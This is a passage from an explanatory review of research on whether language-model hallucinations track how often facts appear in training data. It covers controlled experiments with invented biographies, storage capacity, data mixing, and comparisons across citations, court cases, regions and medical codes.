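The effect of a name's frequency can also depend on the order in which a statement gives the names. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested OLMo 2 on relationships that hold in both directions, such as marriage. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers counted how often each name, including its variants, appears in Dolma, then paired names that appear more than 100,000 times with names that appear fewer than 1,000 times.

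The larger OLMo2-32B accepted 71% of true statements about marriages when the frequent name came first and 45% when it came second. For siblings, the gap was 11 percentage points. It narrowed to 5 points when the rarer name appeared 1,000 to 10,000 times, and to less than 1 point at 10,000 to 100,000. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, so the model gets more training in continuing from their names.

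The number of documents that mention both Maradonas is the same whichever brother comes first, so it could not predict this gap. But every statement in the test was true, so a model that tends to answer "yes" when a sentence starts with a famous name would produce the same result without any information about the marriage. Adding false statements about marriages between equally famous and obscure people would show whether the gap reflects knowledge.

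### Errors copied from the data

A model learns false statements in the same way as true ones. Suppose 900 web pages give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and 100 give it as Kenya. A calibrated base model with no other clues would assign Kenya a probability of about 10%. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would correctly answer Hawaii, but it would always be wrong about a fact that most pages got wrong. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change either result. Real models have other clues, such as the different writing styles of conspiracy sites and encyclopedias.

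Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, tried to find out how many hallucinations have a source like this. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models across nine tasks, used programs to split them into individual claims, and checked the claims against references such as the official index of Python packages. They then searched training data for some of the false claims and sorted these into three types:

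- Type A: the correct fact was in the data.
- Type B: the false claim was in the data, or something there supported it when taken out of context.
- Type C: the data contained neither.

An error can be both type A and type B, as in the Obama example. The researchers give no overall proportions, because the results varied greatly between tasks.

Type B was most common for software packages. The share of invented package names that appeared in the data ranged from 38% for OLMo (28 of 73 names) to 72% for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29). Few of these names came from plainly false statements. Some belonged to packages that developers had since withdrawn, and others to files that existed only within one project.

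Some of these may not be errors. One name on the list, rest_framework, is what programmers correctly write to import a package that the index lists as djangorestframework. Generic names such as "my_class" would also turn up in any large collection of code. The researchers didn't check how often equally plausible names that no model had produced appear in the data, so it isn't clear how many of the matches are coincidences.

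The other tasks gave different results. When models wrongly claimed that a US senator had attended a college, the correct college was often in the data searched for the Llama models, which makes these errors type A. When three models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models had little to copy, so they were probably responding to the question's false premise.

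OLMo was the only one of these models whose training data had been released. For the Llama models, the researchers searched C4, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, another public collection of web text. Searching OpenWebText can't establish whether a name was in GPT-4's training data. Even for OLMo, finding a false claim in the data doesn't prove that the model copied it. Proof would require retraining the model without the documents that contain the claim.

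Type A also includes errors with two different explanations. A senator's real college counts as present in the data if a single Wikipedia article names it. A model that gives the wrong college may have learned the real one too weakly from a few mentions, as the coverage view holds, or learned it well but produced a more common association. Researchers would need to count how often both the correct pairing and competing ones appear in the training data to distinguish these explanations.

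### Why the amount of data cannot settle it

Most studies of rare facts can't separate interference from a lack of coverage, because a rare fact usually has rivals that are more common. Even the experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents has this problem. Removing every page that mentions both Dante and Florence reduces coverage of his birthplace, but it also strengthens his association with Ravenna, where he died, relative to his association with Florence.

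The two novels called *Choke* show which numbers would help. Imagine four training sets of the same total size:

| | Correct statements that Woods wrote his *Choke* | Statements about Palahniuk's *Choke* | False statements that Palahniuk wrote Woods's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Set 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Set 3 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Set 4 | 200 | 400 | 100 |

If only coverage mattered, models trained on sets 1 and 2 would make the same number of errors about Woods's book, and a model trained on set 3 would make fewer. If only relative frequency mattered, models trained on sets 1 and 3 would make the same number of errors, and a model trained on set 2 would make more. Comparing models trained on sets 3 and 4 would show the effect of false statements.

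A developer that disclosed only the size of its training data would report the same figure for all four sets. A breakdown by subject would help little more, since all four could contain the same amount of text about novels. Researchers would need counts for the correct association and the main competing associations, and an estimate of how often the data is wrong. A developer could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of statements, without publishing any of the text.

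## What controlled training shows about repetition, data size and model size

The four training sets for the novels called *Choke* are imaginary, but researchers have trained real models on data containing facts they chose. If two models differ only in how often a fact appeared in training, the difference in repetition must cause any difference in their answers about it. Researchers can also set the number of repetitions exactly, which Kandpal and colleagues didn't do when they deleted documents and retrained a model.

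These experiments address whether low coverage causes hallucination and whether more data or a larger model would remove it, which is the first disagreement between the explanations. "More data" can mean text that repeats facts already in the collection or text that adds new ones, and the two can have opposite effects on the error rate.

### More facts in the same model

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) used a Google database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject might be an album, the relation "track" and the object the name of a song. They turned the facts into short strings and trained models from scratch on only those strings. They then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it supply the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects recorded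 for that pair.

The researchers randomly assigned some subjects to the training data and held others back. The largest model, after long training on the smallest set of facts, hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Every model hallucinated on at least 50% of the facts held back from training. Because the assignment was random, this gap is strong causal evidence for the coverage view, although it compares facts seen many times with facts never seen. The models also had no way to abstain, because their training data contained nothing like "I don't know".

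The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the training sets contained about 6.5 million, 65 million or 556 million facts. For a given training set, larger models and longer training reduced hallucination. Each fact appeared exactly once per pass through the data, and a model needed at least 20 passes to get close to the lowest hallucination rate possible for its size. Reducing the rate on seen facts to 5% required models about ten times as large as the usual guideline recommends for that amount of data. The errors that remained in larger models were harder for a second program to detect.

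Adding facts, by contrast, raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of passes were held constant. Ordinary language models usually improve with more text, and Hron and colleagues think this is because ordinary text repeats the same facts. The capital of France appears more often in a larger web collection, whereas a larger sample of the database only adds facts that the model has never seen.

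The increase has several possible causes. The model has to store more facts in the same number of parameters. It also goes longer between repeats of the same fact, since a pass through ten times as many facts takes ten times as many training steps. If the developer keeps the total amount of training constant, each fact gets fewer repeats. In this study, 520,000 training steps were enough for 200 passes through the smallest set, 20 through the middle one or 2 through the largest.

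Some of the errors on seen facts came from how the model picks its answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% will give a wrong one 5% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gives its most probable answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the error rate on seen facts from about 5% to about 1.5%, so for most of the errors, the right answer was already the most probable one. But when a question had several right answers, such as who wrote a particular paper, the model named fewer of them over repeated attempts at temperature 0.

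After many passes over the training data, models began to do worse on facts held back from training, especially at temperature 0. A developer who repeats data until the model has memorised it may therefore get more false answers about facts outside that data.

### How much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage by counting the bits that a model had learned about invented people. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, because 2^8.5 is roughly 365. Each person's gender, full birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer came to 47.6 bits in total. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the largest data set described 20 million people.

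The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Model design made almost no difference at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, GPT-2's design stored up to 1.3 times as much as designs like those of Llama and Mistral. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses 100 exposures to compare designs because longer training tends to even out the differences.

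As an illustration, we can use the figure of 2 bits per parameter to estimate how full Hron and colleagues' models were. The figure probably overstates how much they stored, because none of them was trained on any fact 1,000 times.

| | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct facts | 6.5 million | 65 million | 556 million |
| Passes in 520,000 training steps | 200 | 20 | 2 |
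| Storage per fact, 1.6 billion parameters | 495 bits | 49 bits | 6 bits |
| Storage per fact, 3 million parameters | 1 bit | 0.1 bits | 0.01 bits |

The largest model had more than enough capacity to store the smallest set, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. On the largest set, it had about 6 bits per fact, too few to store a birthday. The smallest model didn't have enough capacity even for the smallest set.

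Even if the training data covers every fact, a model can still make false statements if it has too little capacity to store those facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* for a model that has seen every true claim in training and must distinguish them from a much larger number of false ones, with no pattern to help. If the model retains b bits per fact and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least about 2^(−b) of the false ones. With 10 bits per fact, that is about one in a thousand. If there are a thousand plausible false claims for every true one, the model will therefore accept at least about as many false claims as true ones. Requiring more confidence before the model accepts a claim would reduce the number of false claims it accepts, but it would also reject some true ones.

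For large models, storage may be less of a problem than repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. That is enough to describe about 294 million of their invented people. If each description took 100 tokens, describing everyone 1,000 times would require 29 trillion tokens, and few rare facts will ever be mentioned 1,000 times.

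Even a few hundred mentions of a fact help a lot. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters were tested on invented facts, and their accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of real text, such as the one by Kandpal and colleagues, suggest that models learn more slowly, perhaps because these studies count documents that mention a person but not the fact being tested.

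Wording also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li compared 1,000 exposures to one fixed text about each person with 1,000 exposures in varied wording. The models stored slightly less from the fixed text. Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work had found a bigger problem with fixed text, which was that a model could complete the memorised sentence but almost never answer a question about the same fact. Repeating exact copies many times may therefore do little to improve a model's answers.

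### Forgetting between mentions

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed how a model responded to each mention of a fact. They resumed pretraining OLMo from saved versions and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps, either copied exactly or reworded, while others appeared only once. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about these subjects.

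The probability jumped after each mention and then declined. The model lost roughly the same share of its gain each time the number of steps since the last mention doubled. Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, so the two ended at about the same level.

Chang and colleagues conclude that gains from repeated mentions of a fact build up only if the gap between mentions is short enough. If the model loses everything it gained from one mention before the next, the gains never build up, however long training continues. They estimated the longest useful gap by extrapolating the forgetting curves beyond their measurements, so its exact length is uncertain. It was much shorter when the model processed fewer texts at each step. If they are right, a fact with 50 mentions could be easier to learn in a small collection than in a large one, where more text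 separates the mentions.

This study also separates the effect of more training from the effect of a larger model. A version of OLMo that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each mention of a fact than one that had processed 170 billion. But the model with 7 billion parameters gained more than the one with 1 billion. More text therefore probably helps by adding mentions of facts. This may be why hallucination in Li and colleagues' checkpoints fell in some subjects but not in others as training continued.

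A larger model can do better even when the training text doesn't change. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five models trained on the same 131 billion tokens, so every fact appeared equally often in each model's training. On a quiz with Romanian and international questions, the model with 1.5 billion parameters got 51.6% right, the one with 3.2 billion got 61.4% and the one with 6 billion got 65.0%. After a model's initial gains, further training improved its score by much less than the difference between sizes.

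### Competition from other text

Adding other text to a model's training data can reduce how much the model stores of the original facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100 million other people until the original biographies made up only an eighth of the training tokens. Each original fact still had 100 exposures, but the models' storage of those facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, storage was lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 exposures and no added text.

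On average, each of the added people appeared less than once, so facts that the model had almost no chance of learning damaged its memory of facts that it saw 100 times. The statistical argument about facts seen only once doesn't predict this damage, because that argument doesn't depend on poor memory. When biographies of just 1,000 people filled the same seven eighths of the data, storage for the original facts didn't fall. Both data sets contained the same amount of text, and the original facts appeared the same number of times during training.

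When each original biography began with a special marker, the damage shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which source was worth remembering. A developer could similarly put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web pages. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%.

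Accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens with the share still at 20%, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The model should have had enough capacity to store the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 140 million bits, and the biographies would need only 15 million in total if each contained about 47 bits.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating training as a choice about where to use limited storage. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the average prediction error by an amount proportional to f, the fact's frequency in the training text. Using the same storage for web text also reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. If the error on web text follows A × M^(−α), where M is the model's storage and A and α are constants, then one more bit reduces it by Aα × M^(−α−1). The fact is worth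 storing only when f exceeds that amount, so the threshold is:

minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

In an experiment with biographies at a wide range of frequencies, the measured exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 predicted from errors on web text. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

On this account, a fact's share of the training text matters, as well as the number of times it appears. A fact mentioned 3,000 times could still be too rare for a small model to learn if those mentions are spread through enough other text.

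The theory also suggests that a developer could teach a model more facts by removing some from its training data. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 1.28 million people, even when their biographies made up 30% of the training text. Keeping only 25%, 50% or 56% of the people gave each remaining biography more repeats and raised accuracy to 24%, 37% and 40% respectively. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was near zero again. As with Miao and Kearns' deliberate repetition, the drawback is a bias towards the people whose biographies are repeated.

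A less wasteful method increases repetition without discarding anyone's biography. The researchers added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation to biographies from Wikipedia. Adding entries equal to 30% of the original text's length increased the number of facts learned 20-fold, even though biographies made up the same share of the training data. As in the example of football clubs and parish churches, the number of tokens on a subject is a poor guide to what a model will learn about it.

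### When false answers begin

Most of these experiments measured recall, which shows only what a model fails to learn. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) also tracked a model's confidence about people absent from its training data. The main model had 44 million parameters and learned from invented biographies that never repeated the same text.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned general patterns, such as how common each university is. It then made almost no progress during a long plateau, whose length grew nearly in proportion to the number of people in the data. It started to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau. During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that link a name to the details about that person. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns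 of a trained one, which determine which words the model uses to make each prediction.

When the model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people it had not seen. Before then, its predictions about them matched the general patterns, so it spread its probability across many universities. Afterward, it was too confident that an unseen person had attended a particular university. It was still less confident than it was about people it had seen, so it had some signal that it could have used to abstain.

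The same training that lets a model answer questions about known people also makes it overconfident about unknown ones, which may be why a little coverage could be worse than none. But the experiment compared people in the training data with people outside it, so it doesn't show that individuals mentioned a few times have the highest error rates.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, apparently because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent names and then use it for the rest. But the model took longer to learn about the rarest people. Training worked best when it started with a small group and added everyone else later. Because repeating some facts can help a model learn others, a fact's own exposure count only partly predicts whether the model will learn it.

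Within a few hundred steps of training on new people after pretraining, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

### Changing how often two things appear together

In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026), Tong, Bai and colleagues tested the view that frequent associations cause errors. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. The sentences about one member of each pair mentioned one institution often and a second rarely. They reversed these frequencies for the other member.

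The experiment used five levels of imbalance, called doses. At dose 0, each person appeared with each of the two institutions in 2 of their 40 sentences. At dose 1, each person appeared with their main institution in 28 sentences and with the other in 2. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact, which kept the total at 40 per person.

They then gave the models a question with two candidate answers and a biography of each candidate. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so only the other facts in them could settle the question. The researchers asked each question once with each institution and measured how much changing the institution shifted the model's preference towards the wrong person. The figures below are differences in log probability per token, averaged over three runs.

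| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The fitted trend rose in all nine runs, but its size varied greatly. If both names were four tokens long, the shift at dose 1 would multiply the odds of the wrong name by about 9.5 in Ministral but by only 1.3 in Llama.

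Because each person had the same number of sentences at every dose, the total amount of text about them can't explain the shift. The result supports the view that the relative frequency of associations matters as well as coverage. But the experiment didn't measure a hallucination rate, and a model can shift towards the wrong name while still giving the right one.

Tong and colleagues similarly limit their causal claim, concluding only that relative frequency can change a model's later preference between candidates. They retrained only the last four layers and a final scaling step of existing models, with two passes over 4,000 sentences. They describe this as continued training, not a reconstruction of the models' original pretraining.

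### From small models to frontier models

Repetition clearly improves recall in small models. In models that always answer, poor recall also means more false statements. Larger models make fewer errors on the same data, but no model in these experiments had an error rate of zero. More data helps when it repeats facts and can hurt when it adds facts that compete with them.

The largest models in the main experiments are far smaller than many that people use:

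| | Largest model | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | 44 million parameters (main model) | Number of people and balance between them | Accuracy and confidence |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | About 0.5 billion | Exposures, model size and added text | Bits stored |
| Hron and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Number of facts, passes and model size | False answers |
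| Tong and colleagues | 3 billion | Frequency of associations | Preference between two names |
| Gu and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Share of training text and model size | Exact recall |
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion | Timing and wording of mentions | Probability of the right answer |

Even BLOOM, from 2022, had about 25 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. Limited computing power is one reason for the gap. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which used invented biographies to study hallucination after fine-tuning, checked its main results on a model with 32 billion parameters but for this reason did not test models with 70 billion or more.

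If Gu and colleagues' relationship held from 7 billion to 700 billion parameters, the minimum frequency would fall by a factor of about 200, and coverage would matter mainly for extremely rare facts. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested. But this estimate extends the relationship to a model a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

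Frontier assistants also go through post-training and can reason before they answer. Both affect whether a gap in knowledge leads to a false statement. The small models in these experiments had little or no chance to abstain. Real training data adds complications because its facts overlap, contradict one another and follow patterns that a model can use to guess.

A developer could test the link directly by inventing 1,000 people and adding mentions of most of them to a frontier model's pretraining data. It might divide them into five groups of 200 and mention each person 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, depending on the group. At 100 tokens per mention, this would add about 22 million tokens, a negligible share of several trillion. The developer would then question the finished assistant about all 1,000 people twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess.

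If the forced answers were no more accurate after a thousand mentions than after one, the claim that repetition improves recall would fail at that scale. If accuracy rose with repetition but the ordinary answers contained equally few false statements at every level, coverage would still affect what the model knew, but no longer how often it hallucinated about these people. Testing whether new facts still crowd out old ones would cost far more, because the developer would have to train two frontier models on different numbers of facts while repeating the test facts equally often in both.

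## Whether differences between subject areas follow coverage

Outside researchers can't control how often a fact appears in a commercial chatbot's training data, so they compare its answers on subjects that the data probably covers well with those on subjects that it probably doesn't. If coverage is the main cause of hallucination, models should make more false statements about little-studied diseases, minor court cases and poor countries. If guessing or interference matters more, the differences should depend on how readily a model answers and how easily it confuses one fact with another.

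### Invented references

References to research papers suit this comparison because anyone can check whether a paper exists and how often other papers cite it. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025, then searched for all 176 works it cited. They chose three mental disorders with different levels of public awareness and research, and asked for a general review and a review of digital treatments for each.

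| Invented references | Prominence | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | High | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | Medium | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Low | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references about depression, as the coverage view predicts. But it did about equally badly on the other two disorders, although researchers have studied one of them, binge eating disorder, more than the other. It did clearly worse on the narrower topic only for binge eating disorder. The 176 references also come from only six texts, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

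Part of the gap may come from how much research there was to cite. The prompts asked for at least 20 references, but researchers had run only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, compared with more than 100 for depression. A model could therefore run out of real trials to cite for binge eating disorder, however well its training data covered them.

Whole disciplines may be too broad to compare. Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 invented 27.3% of its references in the natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities, a difference that was not significant. Comparing subjects across studies is even riskier. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), published rates of invented references range from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how researchers ask for them.

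Some researchers use citation counts to estimate how often a paper appears in training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics. Nineteen of the 100 papers didn't exist. For the other 81, the similarity between the model's details and the correct ones correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the details were almost perfect. The correlation covers only errors in the details of real papers, because invented papers have no citations to count.

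Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, drew 9,108 papers at random from eight fields and thirteen bands of citation counts, instead of letting a model choose the papers. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name each paper's authors from its title and year. The last column below is the average for the three models.

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers they sampled from | Share of the names given that were false |
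|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58% |
| More than 4,096 | under 0.1% | 24% |

The three models did far worse on papers with more than 1,000 citations than Niimi's results would suggest. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 mostly recommended papers it had learned well, while Zhong and colleagues also asked about papers the models hadn't learned. A test that uses examples generated by the model can therefore underestimate the gaps in what it has learned.

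Most of the improvement occurs among papers with more than 256 citations, which make up about 1.5% of the total. For a typical paper, a few dozen extra citations make little difference. Weighting each citation band by its share of all papers would put the proportion of false names at about 95%. The prompt did not let the models abstain, so these rates are closer to a measure of gaps in the models' knowledge than of how often an assistant would volunteer false names.

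Error rates fell as citations rose in all 24 combinations of field and model, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.55. In a regression that controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, the odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of a paper's citations. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of three disorders because the pattern holds within each field and for one type of question.

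Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with two citations or fewer, it could name almost none of the authors without the lists, but it picked the right list about 84% of the time. They conclude that the model had mostly stored the authors and failed to recall them, much as Calderon and colleagues found for facts on Wikipedia. But the model may be able to recognise a real team without memory of the paper, for example because its members have names from the same country. The model did worse when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance.

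### Court cases

The best-known study of legal errors, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), tested models from 2023. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, such as who wrote an opinion or which court decided a case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the models' overall hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2.

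The models hallucinated least about Supreme Court cases and most about district court cases. This fits the coverage view, but questions about lower courts were also harder. A case's citation shows which level of court decided it, so the question "Which court decided this case?" has one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. A model that picked among these at random would be right 100%, 8% and 1% of the time. The researchers also asked whether the higher courts had affirmed or reversed an earlier decision, which a model can guess correctly half the time, but they couldn't ask this about district courts.

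Their comparison within the Supreme Court avoids this problem. They measured each case's prominence by its position in the network of citations between cases. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

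Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on the circuits that cover New York and California and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. A court's influence is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy, and it may also be a poor guide to how much training text covers the court's cases.

In a newer study, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) let the models choose which cases to cite. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations, counting a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The false citation rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

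The newer models also cited less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still produced far fewer false citations, although the coverage view might seem to predict more from a model that relies on obscure cases. This is weak evidence against the view, because GPT-4o may have learned more about obscure cases. But it does show that the prominence of the cases a model cites can't explain differences between models.

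*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models abstain when the right legal authority is missing. In CaseHOLD, an existing test, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five summaries describes the ruling in a case that the passage cites. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case. Six generative models chose one of the wrong summaries in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those 1,670 questions.

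The models had learned a good deal of case law. When Demir hid the passage and showed only the reference to the case, Gemini chose the right summary 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It rarely chose "none of these" when a correct summary was present, but it also often failed to choose it when every summary was wrong. A model can therefore have a high error rate on legal questions because it picks an answer too readily, even if it has learned the subject fairly well.

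### Countries and languages

In tests of knowledge about different countries, language models generally do better on richer ones. *WorldBench*, a 2024 test, compared models' answers with World Bank statistics for each country. Error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, especially in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), a test of Portuguese proverbs.

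Later tests with other kinds of questions have found similar gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and reports substantial regional differences in every model tested. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), models judged whether statements were true, and all were more accurate on statements from the Global North.

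*ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can list facts taken from Wikipedia. Models did best on material about the Americas and Europe and worst on material about Africa and Asia. The study suggests that training data underrepresents Africa and Asia, but it infers this from the scores, so using the same scores as evidence for the coverage view would be circular. About 78% of the questions concern North America, yet models also did very well on South America. If that share reflects how much Wikipedia covers each continent, the scores don't closely follow Wikipedia's coverage.

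The overall *ListQA* score also hides the regional gap, because Africa and Asia contribute so little to it. A model could raise its overall score by learning more about North America while staying as unreliable as before about Kenya.

*TiEBe* covers 13 languages, and most of the text about a region's events may be in a language other than the one a user writes in. For example, a model's training data might mention a Kenyan election 5,000 times in English and 20 times in Swahili. The model might then answer questions about the election correctly in English but not in Swahili, even though its training data includes plenty of text about the election. To separate the effect of place from that of language, researchers would need to ask about the same events in every language and count the mentions in each one.

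### Medical codes

The strongest apparent counterexample comes from Born and colleagues, who found a correlation of about −0.04 between a medical concept's frequency in hospital records and how often models gave it a nonexistent SNOMED code. The correlation was statistically significant but explained only about 0.15% of the variation in the error rate. They found no significant correlation between errors and the frequency of the exact wording in the hospital record, such as a misspelling or a one-off abbreviation.

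This result covers only some of the models' errors, because a model can also give a real code for the wrong concept, which is just as false. The figures below are calculated from the models' results on the test in which they received the phrases to code.

| | Correct code | Real code for another concept | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
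| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Real but wrong codes were two to four times as common as nonexistent ones, and the researchers didn't report whether those errors were more common for rare concepts. Their company's software produced many of the reference answers, so some codes in the middle column may be reasonable alternatives. Even so, the correlation leaves out most of the errors.

A larger weakness is that frequency in hospital records may differ from training frequency, meaning how often the models saw each code in training. If hospital frequency is related to errors only through training frequency, and all the relationships are linear, then:

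correlation of hospital frequency with errors = correlation of hospital frequency with training frequency × correlation of training frequency with errors

The observed −0.04 could be 0.1 × −0.4, if hospital records are a poor guide to training frequency but training frequency matters a lot. It could also be 0.8 × −0.05, if hospital records are a good guide but training frequency hardly matters. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it neither supports nor refutes the coverage view.

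The errors suggest that a phrase's frequency in hospital records is a poor guide to its coverage in training data. The phrases most likely to receive nonexistent codes were mostly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. These are common in hospital records, but a web page that explains MCV to patients is unlikely to give its SNOMED code.

Interference between catalogues may also contribute. For MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which it had apparently learned from another medical catalogue, LOINC, where 787-2 is a correct code for this measurement.

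Another of their measures fits the coverage view slightly better. Models were more likely to give nonexistent codes for specific concepts than for general ones, perhaps because general codes appear more often in training data. But the correlation was also small, at 0.09.

In the study by Born and colleagues, giving the models a list of real codes to choose from almost eliminated nonexistent ones. But the share of codes that were correct also fell, from about 70% when the models worked from memory to 16–20%, so counting only nonexistent codes would make this system look almost perfect. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) also reports that a list almost eliminated nonexistent codes, for a different catalogue and most of the 33 models it tested.

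Researchers could run a better test on an open model with searchable training data. Each SNOMED code is a distinctive string of digits, so they could count how often it appears in the data without matching different wordings of a fact. They could then compare those counts with both kinds of error.

### Why subject averages mislead

Even with exact counts for each subject, researchers could reach the wrong conclusion if they compared only averages. Suppose a model never abstains and answers 100 questions about which country a river is in and 100 about the serial numbers of court cases.

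| | Mentions of each fact in training | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure rivers | 5 | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Famous rivers | 500 | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Obscure court cases | 5 | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Famous court cases | 500 | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Within each subject, the model makes fewer errors about facts with more mentions. But court facts average 401 mentions and have a 58% error rate, while river facts average 104 mentions and have a 17% error rate. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that coverage increases hallucination. Pooling all 200 questions gives the same misleading result, with the model getting 34% of the obscure facts wrong and 41% of the famous ones.

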